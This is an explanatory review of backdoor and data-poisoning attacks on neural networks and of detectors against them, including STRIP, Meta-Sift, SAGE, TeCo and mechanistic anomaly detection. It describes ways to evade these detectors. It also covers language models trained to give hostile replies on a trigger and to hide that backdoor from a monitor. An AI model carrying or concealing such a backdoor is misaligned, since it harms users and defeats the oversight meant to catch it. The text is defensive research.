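Distance scores catch the square triggers easily because these triggers push most images well past the decision boundary. An attacker computes an adversarial change separately for each image but uses the same trigger on every image, so the trigger must be strong enough to move even the images that start farthest from the boundary across it.

In an invented example with two-dimensional feature vectors, clean dogs lie around (0, 0), clean fish lie around (10, 0), and the boundary between them is the vertical line x = 5. An attacker moves a dog from (0, 0) to (5.1, 0), where the network labels it a fish. A trigger moves the same dog from (0, 0) to (8, 6).

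| Input | Distance past the boundary | Distance from the centre of the clean fish |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Triggered image | 3 | 6.3 |

A stability test catches the adversarial example but misses the triggered image, which is too far past the boundary. A distance score can catch both, and the triggered image is easier to detect because it has also moved in a direction where clean fish images don't vary.

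This is why Jin and colleagues had to leave out some well-known detectors. Feature squeezing failed because a white square survives a median filter, so the model's probabilities hardly change. Region-based classification, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer, also failed because most of the copies kept the attacker's label.

Model mutation can be adapted to catch attacks planted during training by running it twice. The first round is the usual test for adversarial examples, with small changes to the network's weights. The second uses larger changes, which alter the label of most clean images too but not of triggered ones, so the detector rejects inputs whose label stays the same. This worked less well than the other methods, with an average AUROC of 0.88 on the four backdoors, because some triggered images lie close to the decision boundary. The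 builder also has to find weight changes large enough to disturb clean images but too small to disturb triggered ones. Without triggered images to test, the builder can check only that the changes disturb clean images.

A similar reversed test using dropout worked on the larger face networks but not on the digit network, which is so small that switching off units also disturbs the backdoor.

### Predictions that are too stable

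*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector based on this reversal. It is designed for a customer who has bought a trained network, can't see inside it and has a small set of clean images. The detector blends the input with many clean images, one at a time, and runs the network on each blend. Blending a clean handwritten 8 with a 5 or a 3 changes the prediction, but if the 8 carries a trigger for "7", the network predicts 7 every time.

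The score is the average entropy of the predictions. Li and colleagues used the same formula in 2025, when they covered parts of the image with a dark square, but their detector rejects inputs with high entropy, while this one rejects inputs with low entropy.

Here too, the score measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not whether its answers agree across blends. Clean digits averaged only 0.196 bits, about the entropy of a 97% to 3% split, so the network was probably often confident even when it gave different answers for different blends. This may be one reason the detector had real trouble only with the digits.

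With 100 blends per input and a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught all 2,000 triggered images in four of five combinations of dataset and trigger. In the fifth, the square trigger on digits, it missed 1.85%. It also worked against a trigger that was 90% transparent, one that covered the entire image, and ten triggers in the same network. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs, and processing them took about 6 milliseconds.

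#### Setting the threshold

The customer has no triggered images, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of the clean images and set the threshold at its 1st percentile. For the digits, where the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.074, the threshold is 0.026.

Fitting the threshold this way works only for moderate false positive rates. At 0.05%, the threshold for the digits drops below zero. Entropy can't be negative, so the detector would never reject anything. A builder who expects few attacks and needs very few false alarms would have to set the threshold some other way.

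Contaminated reference data can also distort the fit. For one trigger on CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If about 7.5% of the customer's supposedly clean images carried the trigger and had an entropy near zero, the mean would fall and the standard deviation would rise enough to bring the 1% threshold down to zero.

#### Triggers that depend on the image

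The detector relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the picture. Attackers can train a network so that the trigger works only on certain classes, and blending the picture with another image may then stop the trigger from working. In one such network, the trigger fooled the classifier on 98.2% of images from seven chosen classes but on only 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a customer without triggered examples wouldn't know where to set the threshold between them. Gao and colleagues accept that the detector isn't effective against this kind of attack.

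They also tried an attack on the score itself, training the network to answer blends of triggered images at random. Clean and triggered images then had similar entropies, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. But clean images now scored above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, when about 1 is normal. A customer could notice this and reject the network, though the detector still couldn't tell which inputs carried the trigger.

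Much of the evidence on backdoor defences shares the limits of these two studies. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers in *SoK* and found that over 73% of the defences had been tried on MNIST or CIFAR-10, mostly with simple, visible triggers. They write in the introduction that defences are "almost never" tested against an adaptive attacker, but by their own count about 58% of the papers considered one. When they ran a selection of defences themselves, outlier filters often left backdoors active on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. One of these filters, Scale-Up, screens inputs at test time.

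### When the poisoned network computes the features

So far the reference data has been clean and the triggers crude. But a distance score uses feature vectors that the network computes from the reference images. An attacker who poisons the training data can influence those vectors even when the images are perfectly clean, which someone making an adversarial example cannot do.

In a backdoored network, the feature vectors of triggered images tend to form a separate cluster from the clean images of the class that the attacker chose. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give two possible explanations in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it outweighs everything else in the image, or it may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its main task. In either case, a distance score can measure the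 separation, and a family of defences assumes that the separation will be there.

Qi and colleagues asked whether poisoning alone could remove it. They designed training images that made the network combine the trigger with the picture's ordinary content instead of relying on the trigger alone. To measure the result, they used the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the other:

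$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If a poisoned image's average distance is 4 from other poisoned images and 5 from clean ones, its score is 0.2. A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and one near 0 means they overlap. On CIFAR-10, six older attacks had average scores between 0.26 and 0.47, while the two new ones had 0.11 and 0.09.

Defences that rely on the separation therefore failed against the new attacks. The strongest of the four tested removed at least 96% of the poisoned images from each older attack, but only 6.9% from one new attack and none from the other. With no defence in place, the new attacks' triggers still worked 76.5% and 97.5% of the time.

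These defences clean a training set rather than screen test inputs, so their results don't apply directly to kernel density or the Mahalanobis distance. The test images also had a different version of the trigger from the training images, and may have stood out more. Some separation between poisoned and clean images remained when the researchers used the true labels to find the best dividing line. Distance scores seem likely to lose much of their advantage against such a backdoor, but measuring how much would require repeating Jin and colleagues' experiment with these triggers.

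An attacker who only poisons data also faces limits. The new attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe a general trade-off in which more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, they repaired every poisoned network they tested using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, losing at most two percentage points of accuracy. But they found that attackers who can set the network's parameters escape much of the trade-off. Qi and colleagues similarly note that only attackers who controlled training had made the feature vectors overlap completely. Customers who outsource training are exposed to such attackers.

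### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who controls training can plant some backdoors that no one with realistic computing power can detect. The impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues, by contrast, holds however much computing power the defender has.

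One of the proofs uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest trainer can use a signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model, and a customer who only submits inputs and reads the answers can't detect it. The other proof covers a narrower class of models, built by training a simple model on fixed random functions of the input. In these models, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer can use the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so inspecting the data for poison would not reveal the backdoor.

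Both proofs concern an examiner who looks for a backdoor in the model. Unlike this examiner, a test-time detector sees the triggered input when it arrives. The proofs don't establish whether a detector could recognise that input, but they mean that a builder can't rely on checking the model first.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that ordinary poisoning can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose the network can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of the poisoned data. A defender who has as many labelled examples and knows the training procedure can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the network, and the backdoor doesn't work.

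Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attacker's success rate and the defender's accuracy in reconstructing the rule rose together as the number of examples grew, but with the hard rule both stayed at chance.

This limits the cryptographic result, but it helps test-time detectors less than one might hope. The defender in the proof has labelled examples of triggered inputs, whereas a detector usually must recognise a trigger its builders have never seen. The proof also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs later used to judge the backdoor. That appears to exclude the attacks of Qi and colleagues, whose triggers differ between training and test.

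### Test inputs that nobody has altered

The claim about weak detectors is most convincing for targeted poisoning. In the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, the network misclassifies an ordinary, unaltered photograph of a fish, so there is no manipulation to detect. The photograph is a clean input by the usual definition, and rejecting it would be a false alarm. Because the input doesn't need to be altered, the attack is useful where an adversarial example is impossible, for instance at a staffed security desk where a person can't put on odd glasses to fool the face recognition system.

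A detector that uses only the pixels, such as one based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, should score this fish like any other fish. Checking for low-confidence predictions wouldn't help either. When the builders trained only the last layer, the poisoned networks gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%.

The feature vector may still reveal the attack, depending on how the builders train the network. If they train only the last layer, every image keeps the same feature vector. Shafahi and colleagues found that the decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, enough that the network labels the target fish a dog even though its feature vector is still that of a fish.

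A kernel density detector would compare the fish with clean dogs and quite possibly reject it, because few of them are nearby. The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues would probably accept it, because that score uses the distance to the nearest class mean, and the mean of the fish class is close. These are deductions from the geometry, since Shafahi and colleagues ran no detectors. They also depend on clean reference data. The poison image is labeled "dog" and lies right beside the fish, so if it is among the reference dogs, it makes the fish look more like a normal dog.

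A single poison image fails when every layer is trained, because training adjusts the early layers until the poison's feature vector is back among the images that share its label, while the target's stays where it was. To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poison images made from different originals, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. Training couldn't easily separate all of them from the target. In the successful attacks, the target's feature vector moved with them into the wrong class, while the boundary between the classes hardly moved.

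This attack is much harder to detect. The target is an ordinary photograph, and its feature vector now lies close to those of clean reference images from the class the network predicts, so clean reference data doesn't help. But the attack is less reliable, succeeding on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified with the least confidence. Such unusual pictures are also more likely to set off a detector, but that would also be true with a clean network.

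### Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

A detector has even less information to use when the attacker wants the network to fail on every input. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used adversarial examples as training data. They started with a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, altered every training image by at most 8/255 per pixel value to fool that network, and kept the original labels. A new 18-layer network trained on the altered images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after normal training and 10% for random guessing.

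Random noise with the same limit lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so the damage comes from what the changes contain. An adversarial change that makes a network classify a hen as an ostrich adds features of an ostrich. Training on that picture with the label "hen" teaches the new network to associate those features with "hen". When Fowl and colleagues changed the labels to the first network's predictions for the altered images, training worked almost as well as on clean images.

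The attack doesn't alter the test images. If the builders set the threshold on clean images that weren't used in training, those images and the test images are exchangeable, however badly the network has learned. A detector with a target false positive rate of 5% will therefore reject about 5% of the test images, even though the network misclassifies nearly 94% of them.

If the builders took the reference images from the altered training set, clean inputs would look unusual and the detector might reject many of them, which is the opposite of the effect in the last section. Builders would hardly need this warning, since testing the network's accuracy on clean images would show the damage before deployment. The detector might be more useful earlier, for checking the training set. The poisons are adversarial examples, so it could find them if the builders had a clean network and clean reference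 data.

### What a detector could see in each case

Direct tests of these detectors support the table's entries for adversarial examples and simple backdoors with clean reference data. Most of the other entries are deductions from how the attacks and the scores work.

| Attack | With clean reference data | With contaminated reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Distance from clean data or an unstable prediction, unless the attacker adapts to the detector | Less or nothing, if the poisons resemble the attack or shift the threshold |
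| Backdoor with a simple trigger | An unusual feature vector and often a prediction that is too stable | Less or nothing, if reference images carry the trigger |
| Backdoor designed to blend in | Probably only a small difference in the feature vectors | Probably even less |
| Targeted poisoning, only the last layer trained | No alteration, but perhaps a feature vector that doesn't fit the predicted class | The poisons can hide the mismatch |
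| Targeted poisoning, all layers trained | No alteration, and a feature vector that fits the predicted class | The same |
| Poisoning to lower overall accuracy | Nothing unusual about the test input | Clean inputs may look unusual and cause false alarms |

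## Where can trustworthy reference data come from, and can a detector do without it?

Developers who take their own photographs can set some aside as reference data and be fairly sure that those images are clean. But many models learn from data that nobody has checked. CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, learned from 400 million image–text pairs from the internet.

Datasets of this size often list web addresses instead of storing the pictures, so whoever controls an address decides what later users download. Han and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Carlini and co-authors examined two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the data by buying expired domains that the datasets pointed to. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, and Zeng and colleagues note that some published attacks don't need a higher rate. If the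 dataset's creators record a checksum for each image, users can detect images that were swapped later, but not images that were already poisoned when the checksums were recorded.

When poison is this rare, a small random sample is usually clean. But a detector needs about 10,500 reference images when only one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a sample that large has a 65% chance of including at least one poisoned image. If poisoned images are more common or concentrated in one class, builders need some way to pick out the clean ones.

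### Human inspectors and automatic filters

The obvious way to get trustworthy reference data is to have people inspect the images. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each set, a different attack had poisoned 100 of the images. Three people inspected each set, seeing every image with its label.

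| What the attacks changed | Number of attacks | Average share of poisons missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Images and labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Images only | 5 | Over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poisons, so the professional inspectors did little better than chance when the labels were correct.

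If inspectors discard every image they flag, these rates leave about 11 poisons among 830 images when the attack changed both images and labels. That is 1.3%, still more than the 0.8% that ruined one backdoor-removal method in the earlier contamination tests. When the attack changed only the images, contamination falls only from 10% to 9.5%. The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, and people might notice more in larger images.

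Zeng and colleagues also tried five automatic filters, each of which kept the 100 least suspicious images per class. In one test, 10% of the dog images were poisoned with Narcissus, a backdoor attack that adds a faint pattern to images without changing their labels. One filter used the trained network to reconstruct a typical dog image and kept the 100 images closest to it. All 100 were poisoned, whereas a random 100 would have included about 90 clean images. The network had learned from the poisoned data, so its typical dog presumably contained the pattern.

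### Splitting the data with Meta-Sift

A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, because it has never seen the trigger and many of the labels are wrong. Zeng and colleagues based their own method, Meta-Sift, on this idea. It looks for a subset $B$ of the data such that a model trained on $B$ has the highest possible loss on the rest:

$$\max_B \sum_{z \notin B} L\big(\theta^*(B), z\big), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z),$$

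where $z$ is an image with its label and $L$ is the loss. A model trained only on poisons would also do badly on clean images, so $B$ has to contain at least half of the data, and the method assumes that most images are clean. $B$ must also contain equally many images from each class. Otherwise, leaving out a whole class would be an easy way to produce a high loss.

With 50,000 images there are $2^{50{,}000}$ possible subsets, far too many to try. Meta-Sift therefore gives each image a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 instead of placing it wholly in one part:

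$$\max_v \sum_i (1-v_i)\,L\big(\theta^*(v), z_i\big), \qquad \theta^*(v) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i v_i\,L(\theta, z_i).$$

Suppose a model trained mostly on clean images has a loss of 0.2 on a clean image and 5 on a poison. If the model hardly changes, lowering the clean image's weight from 1 to 0 adds 0.2 to the first sum, while doing the same to the poison adds 5. Most weights have to stay high, so it is best to lower the poisons' weights.

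Adjusting 50,000 separate weights would still be slow, so a small network calculates each image's weight from its loss. The algorithm first trains the classifier for one pass over all the data. On the second pass, for each batch, it makes a trial update to the classifier, adjusts the weighting network according to the result, and then makes the actual update to the classifier with the new weights.

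The outcome depends partly on random factors such as the order of the batches, so Zeng and colleagues train five classifiers, each with its own weighting network. Each pair scores a differently cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of the data, and the images with the highest average weights in each class become the reference set.

In tests against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift picked 1,000 images each time, none of them poisoned. It did equally well against nine attacks on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. It took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, while three of the five older filters took more than 5,400. The poison-image detector from the contamination tests caught 88.5% of images with a simple trigger when Meta-Sift chose its reference images, compared with 89.3% when the reference images were known to be clean and 44.9% when they were chosen at random.

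Meta-Sift starts to include poisoned images if it selects too many. From a dataset of 39,209 traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had only flipped labels, but about 2,000 when the attacker used Narcissus. Narcissus may be harder to filter out because its patterns push an image strongly towards the class it is already labelled with, so a model trained on clean data could have a low loss on the poisoned images too.

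An attacker who knows about Meta-Sift could try to exploit this. Zeng and colleagues altered poisons from three attacks to give them a low loss under a clean model or high weights from the trained weighting networks. The altered poisons got higher weights, but none made it into the top 1,000. These attacks didn't account for how the networks would change when retrained on the altered data. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack could succeed.

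One drawback of sifted data is its small size. A couple of thousand images are too few to set a detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.01%.

Second, the images are no longer a random sample of clean inputs. Meta-Sift tends to select images that a classifier labels easily even after cropping and blurring, and a detector probably also scores such images as normal. In an extreme case, the selection would keep only the half of the clean images with the lowest detector scores. A threshold that accepts 95% of those would reject 52.5% of all clean images. The test with the poison-image detector measured how many poisons it caught, but not whether false alarms increased.

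### A few verified examples

Han and colleagues start with far fewer trusted images, but include some known to be poisoned. For CIFAR-10 their method, SAGE, uses just 22, made up of two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on other images turns every picture into a feature vector. Let $g_j$ be 1 if verified image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and let $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ be the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of images $i$ and $j$. The score of an unverified image $i$ is

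$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)\big)},$$

and SAGE removes the image if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons, 0.6 to the two clean images of its class and 0.2 to the other 18. With $\tau = 13$ its score is 0.93, so SAGE removes it. With $\tau = 3.5$ its score is only 0.38, because the 20 clean images together outweigh the two poisons. Han and colleagues report learned values of $\tau$ close to both in two tuning experiments, so $\tau$ should be chosen with some care.

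SAGE was tested on CIFAR-10 against three targeted attacks, including the one by Shafahi and colleagues, with 500 poisons among 50,000 training images. On average, it removed 769 to 995 images, including at least 480 of the poisons in every setting. No attack then succeeded in more than 5% of trials, although the strongest had succeeded every time without a defence. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE caught only about half of the poisons, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

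Cleaned training data could supply a detector's reference set. With 20 poisoned images left among about 49,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a two-thirds chance of containing none. Meta-Sift did better, selecting 1,000 images with no poison in every CIFAR-10 test. Han and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, but they used Meta-Sift to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images, which it wasn't designed to do. It removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images.

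The hard part of using SAGE is finding the two confirmed poisons. If 1% of the data is poisoned, 200 random images contain two on average. Inspectors who miss 86% of poisons would have to look at about 1,430 images to find two, and they would also flag about 130 clean ones. Someone would then have to determine which flags were right. Han and colleagues envision a forensic expert doing this, perhaps while investigating a past attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the expert would have to examine about 20,000 images to find two poisons.

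The clean examples need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking two per class, the number of clean images wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. They didn't test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is a poison, or if an attacker makes the poisons unlike one another. Dissimilar poisons would undermine the method because it finds poisons by their similarity to known ones.

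### Relying on an outside model

Another option is to trust a model that someone else has trained. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use a version of CLIP, which can classify pictures by comparing them with the names of the classes, without any training on the task. They calculate two scores for each training image $x$ with label $y$:

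$$s_{\text{CLIP}} = -\ln p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x), \qquad s_{\text{model}} = -\ln p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x).$$

A high first score suggests that the label is wrong. If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and labels it "speed limit", CLIP might give that label a probability of 0.001, for a score of 6.9. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1. The second score comes from the builders' own network after five passes through the data. A low second score is suspicious, because networks tend to learn a trigger faster than ordinary content. It can expose poisoned examples whose labels are correct.

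Xu and colleagues form a clean subset by excluding the 20% of images with the highest first score and the 20% with the lowest second score. They also retrain the network to remove what it learned from the most suspicious images. On CIFAR-10, this treatment reduced the average success rate of eleven attacks' triggers from 97.2% to 0.2% without lowering the network's accuracy.

These figures show that the complete procedure works, but they don't show that the clean subset is free of poison. Xu and colleagues also tested the subset with four older defences that normally require clean data. Three did better with it than with a guaranteed clean set, but the subset was also much larger, at about 70% of the training data compared with 5%. For a detector, the subset has the same problem as Meta-Sift's selection, because it leaves out clean images that are hard for CLIP to classify.

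The procedure works only if CLIP is reasonably good at the task. It worked in nearly all of the tests on 17 datasets with three attacks, but it failed against one attack on photographs of house numbers, where the trigger still worked every time. CLIP's accuracy on those photographs was 13.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

CLIP also has to be clean, and the version used here was trained on LAION-2B, a web dataset from the same project as LAION-400M. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of a compromised CLIP by planting a backdoor in it. The defence still removed the network's own backdoor and didn't transfer CLIP's backdoor to it. But they used only a simple patch as the trigger, which the second score can detect without CLIP. A subtler trigger planted in both models would be a harder test.

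### Assuming that poisons form a separate group

If the poisoned images in a class form a separate group, builders may be able to find them without any clean examples. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, computes the direction in which a class's feature vectors vary the most and flags the images that lie farthest along it.

Suppose a share $\gamma$ of a class is poisoned and the poisons lie at distance $d$ from the clean images on average. If both groups have variance 1 in the direction that separates them, the whole class has variance

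$$1 + \gamma(1-\gamma)d^2.$$

With $d = 6$ and 10% poison, the variance along the direction separating poisoned from clean images is 4.2. If the variance of clean images is no more than 2 in any other direction, the poisons determine the main direction and the method detects them. With 1% poison, the variance is only 1.4, so the main direction reflects some ordinary difference between clean images and the method misses the poisons. A larger poisoned group increases the variance more, which hurts a Mahalanobis detector but helps this method.

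Zeng and colleagues included it among their five filters. Against three of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, including the one by Shafahi and colleagues, the images it ranked least suspicious contained more poison than a random selection.

Activation clustering divides each class's feature vectors into two clusters and flags the smaller one. This works if the class contains poisoned images and they are the minority. If most of the class is poisoned, the method removes the clean images and keeps the poisoned ones. If none of it is poisoned, the smaller cluster may be clean images that share some ordinary feature, such as dogs photographed from the side.

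Han and colleagues tested activation clustering and SPECTRE, a more robust version of the spectral method, on four backdoor attacks that each poisoned 10% of one class without changing the labels. Three of the attacks come from Wicked Oddities, a method that selects which images to poison. The table shows how often the triggers still worked after the builders removed the flagged images and retrained the network.

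| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked, patch trigger | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked, blended trigger | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Wicked, wave pattern | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering almost eliminated the first backdoor but had no effect on the other three. The attacker in these cases only chose which images to poison, whereas Qi and colleagues designed poisons to blend in with clean feature vectors. SAGE was more consistent because it had two known poisons as examples of what to look for, though the triggers still worked in up to 46% of cases.

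### Consistency under image corruption

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, a test-time detector that needs no clean data and uses only the network's final answers. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to each input at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the network's answer changes, or 6 if the answer never changes. TeCo's score for the input is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

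The assumption is that a clean image withstands different corruptions about equally well, while a trigger may survive some and fail quickly under others. In an invented example with four corruptions, the predicted class of a clean image changes at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3, which gives a score of 0.43. The predicted class of a triggered image changes at levels 1, 6, 6 and 1, which gives 2.5.

Liu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.943 across seven backdoor attacks, five datasets and four kinds of network. But the detector needs a threshold, and nobody can calibrate one without clean data. With a fixed threshold of 1, its average accuracy was about 79%, ranging from 65% to 92% depending on the dataset and kind of network. It also needs up to 75 extra runs of the network for every input.

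A later test found much weaker performance. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measured defences by

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{clean}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the reduction in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. TeCo averaged 0.674 on CIFAR-10, and scored exactly 0.5 against WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly. Liu and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.915 for the same attack, dataset and type of network. Keenan and colleagues used only five kinds of corruption and half as much poison, which may account for some of the gap.

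An attacker who controls training can also target the assumption directly. Liu and colleagues trained networks to respond to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. For a patch trigger, this lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.911 to between 0.576 and 0.675, but it also badly damaged the backdoor or the network's accuracy. For a trigger tailored to each image, the AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the trigger still worked 91.7% of the time and accuracy on clean images dropped by only three points. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the attacker has to give something up, but the loss here seems small. However, the same attack barely affected the detector on two other datasets.

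TeCo would probably miss many adversarial examples. An image that has only just crossed a decision boundary may change class at level 1 under every corruption, which would give it a score of zero.

### Whether the model works as it does on trusted data

A network can label a picture "aeroplane" because the picture shows wings or because it contains a trigger. The goal of mechanistic anomaly detection is to determine whether a model produced its output in the same way as it does on a trusted set of inputs. Keenan and colleagues test this without using feature vectors, which attackers can manipulate.

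They make many slightly altered versions of the network and record how the loss on each input changes from one version to the next. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. Let $w$ be the altered parameters, $D_T$ the trusted set and $\hat y$ the original network's prediction for the test input $x$. The simplest version of the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z \in D_T} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\, \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big),$$

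and a low score is suspicious. Using the prediction $\hat y$ as the label means that the detector doesn't need to know the right answer.

Suppose a trusted photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in three versions of the network. If a clean test image has losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, their correlation with the photograph's losses is 1. If a triggered image has losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, the correlation is about −0.2.

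To produce the altered versions, the algorithm starts from the trained network and repeatedly takes a small step to reduce the loss on clean data, adds noise, and pulls the parameters back towards their original values. Most of the changes it tries therefore have little effect on clean inputs. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must depend largely on such changes, because otherwise it would have damaged the network's ordinary accuracy.

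They checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters. For clean images, 208 directions in parameter space accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared length, while triggered images required 1,605. This supports the argument, but the value in their theoretical condition for successful detection was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold of 1. The same calculation is not possible for a large network.

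Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on image backdoors with 5% of the training data poisoned. Its best version for judging inputs one at a time averaged a DER of 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. STRIP, which blends inputs with clean images, came next at 0.833. They set each test-time detector's threshold to get the highest DER on the test data, which a builder couldn't do. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, their detector scored 0.63, not far above a defence that does nothing.

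The results for language models are more striking. In one test, the model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for one based on the Mahalanobis distance. In another, the attacker trained the model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. That detector had an AUROC of 0.660, while the new one had 1.000. But no attacker tried to evade the new detector, for example by making the losses on triggered inputs follow those on clean ones.

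The evidence on adversarial examples is preliminary. Keenan and colleagues ran clean, triggered and adversarial images through a backdoored CIFAR-10 network and plotted them so that images with similar loss patterns lay close together. Within each class, the adversarial images formed a group separate from the clean ones. They also found that, in language models trained to follow different rules when answering different characters, the loss patterns separated responses by both the rule the model had used and the words it produced.

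This detector still needs clean data. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, it used 2,500 images to generate the altered networks and another 2,500 for comparison. Builders also have to trust how the model processes these inputs, because it could reach a correct answer through an abnormal process. Keenan and colleagues report that a much smaller trusted set is enough, and that performance declines only gradually as the share of the set containing the attacker's trigger rises to 5%.
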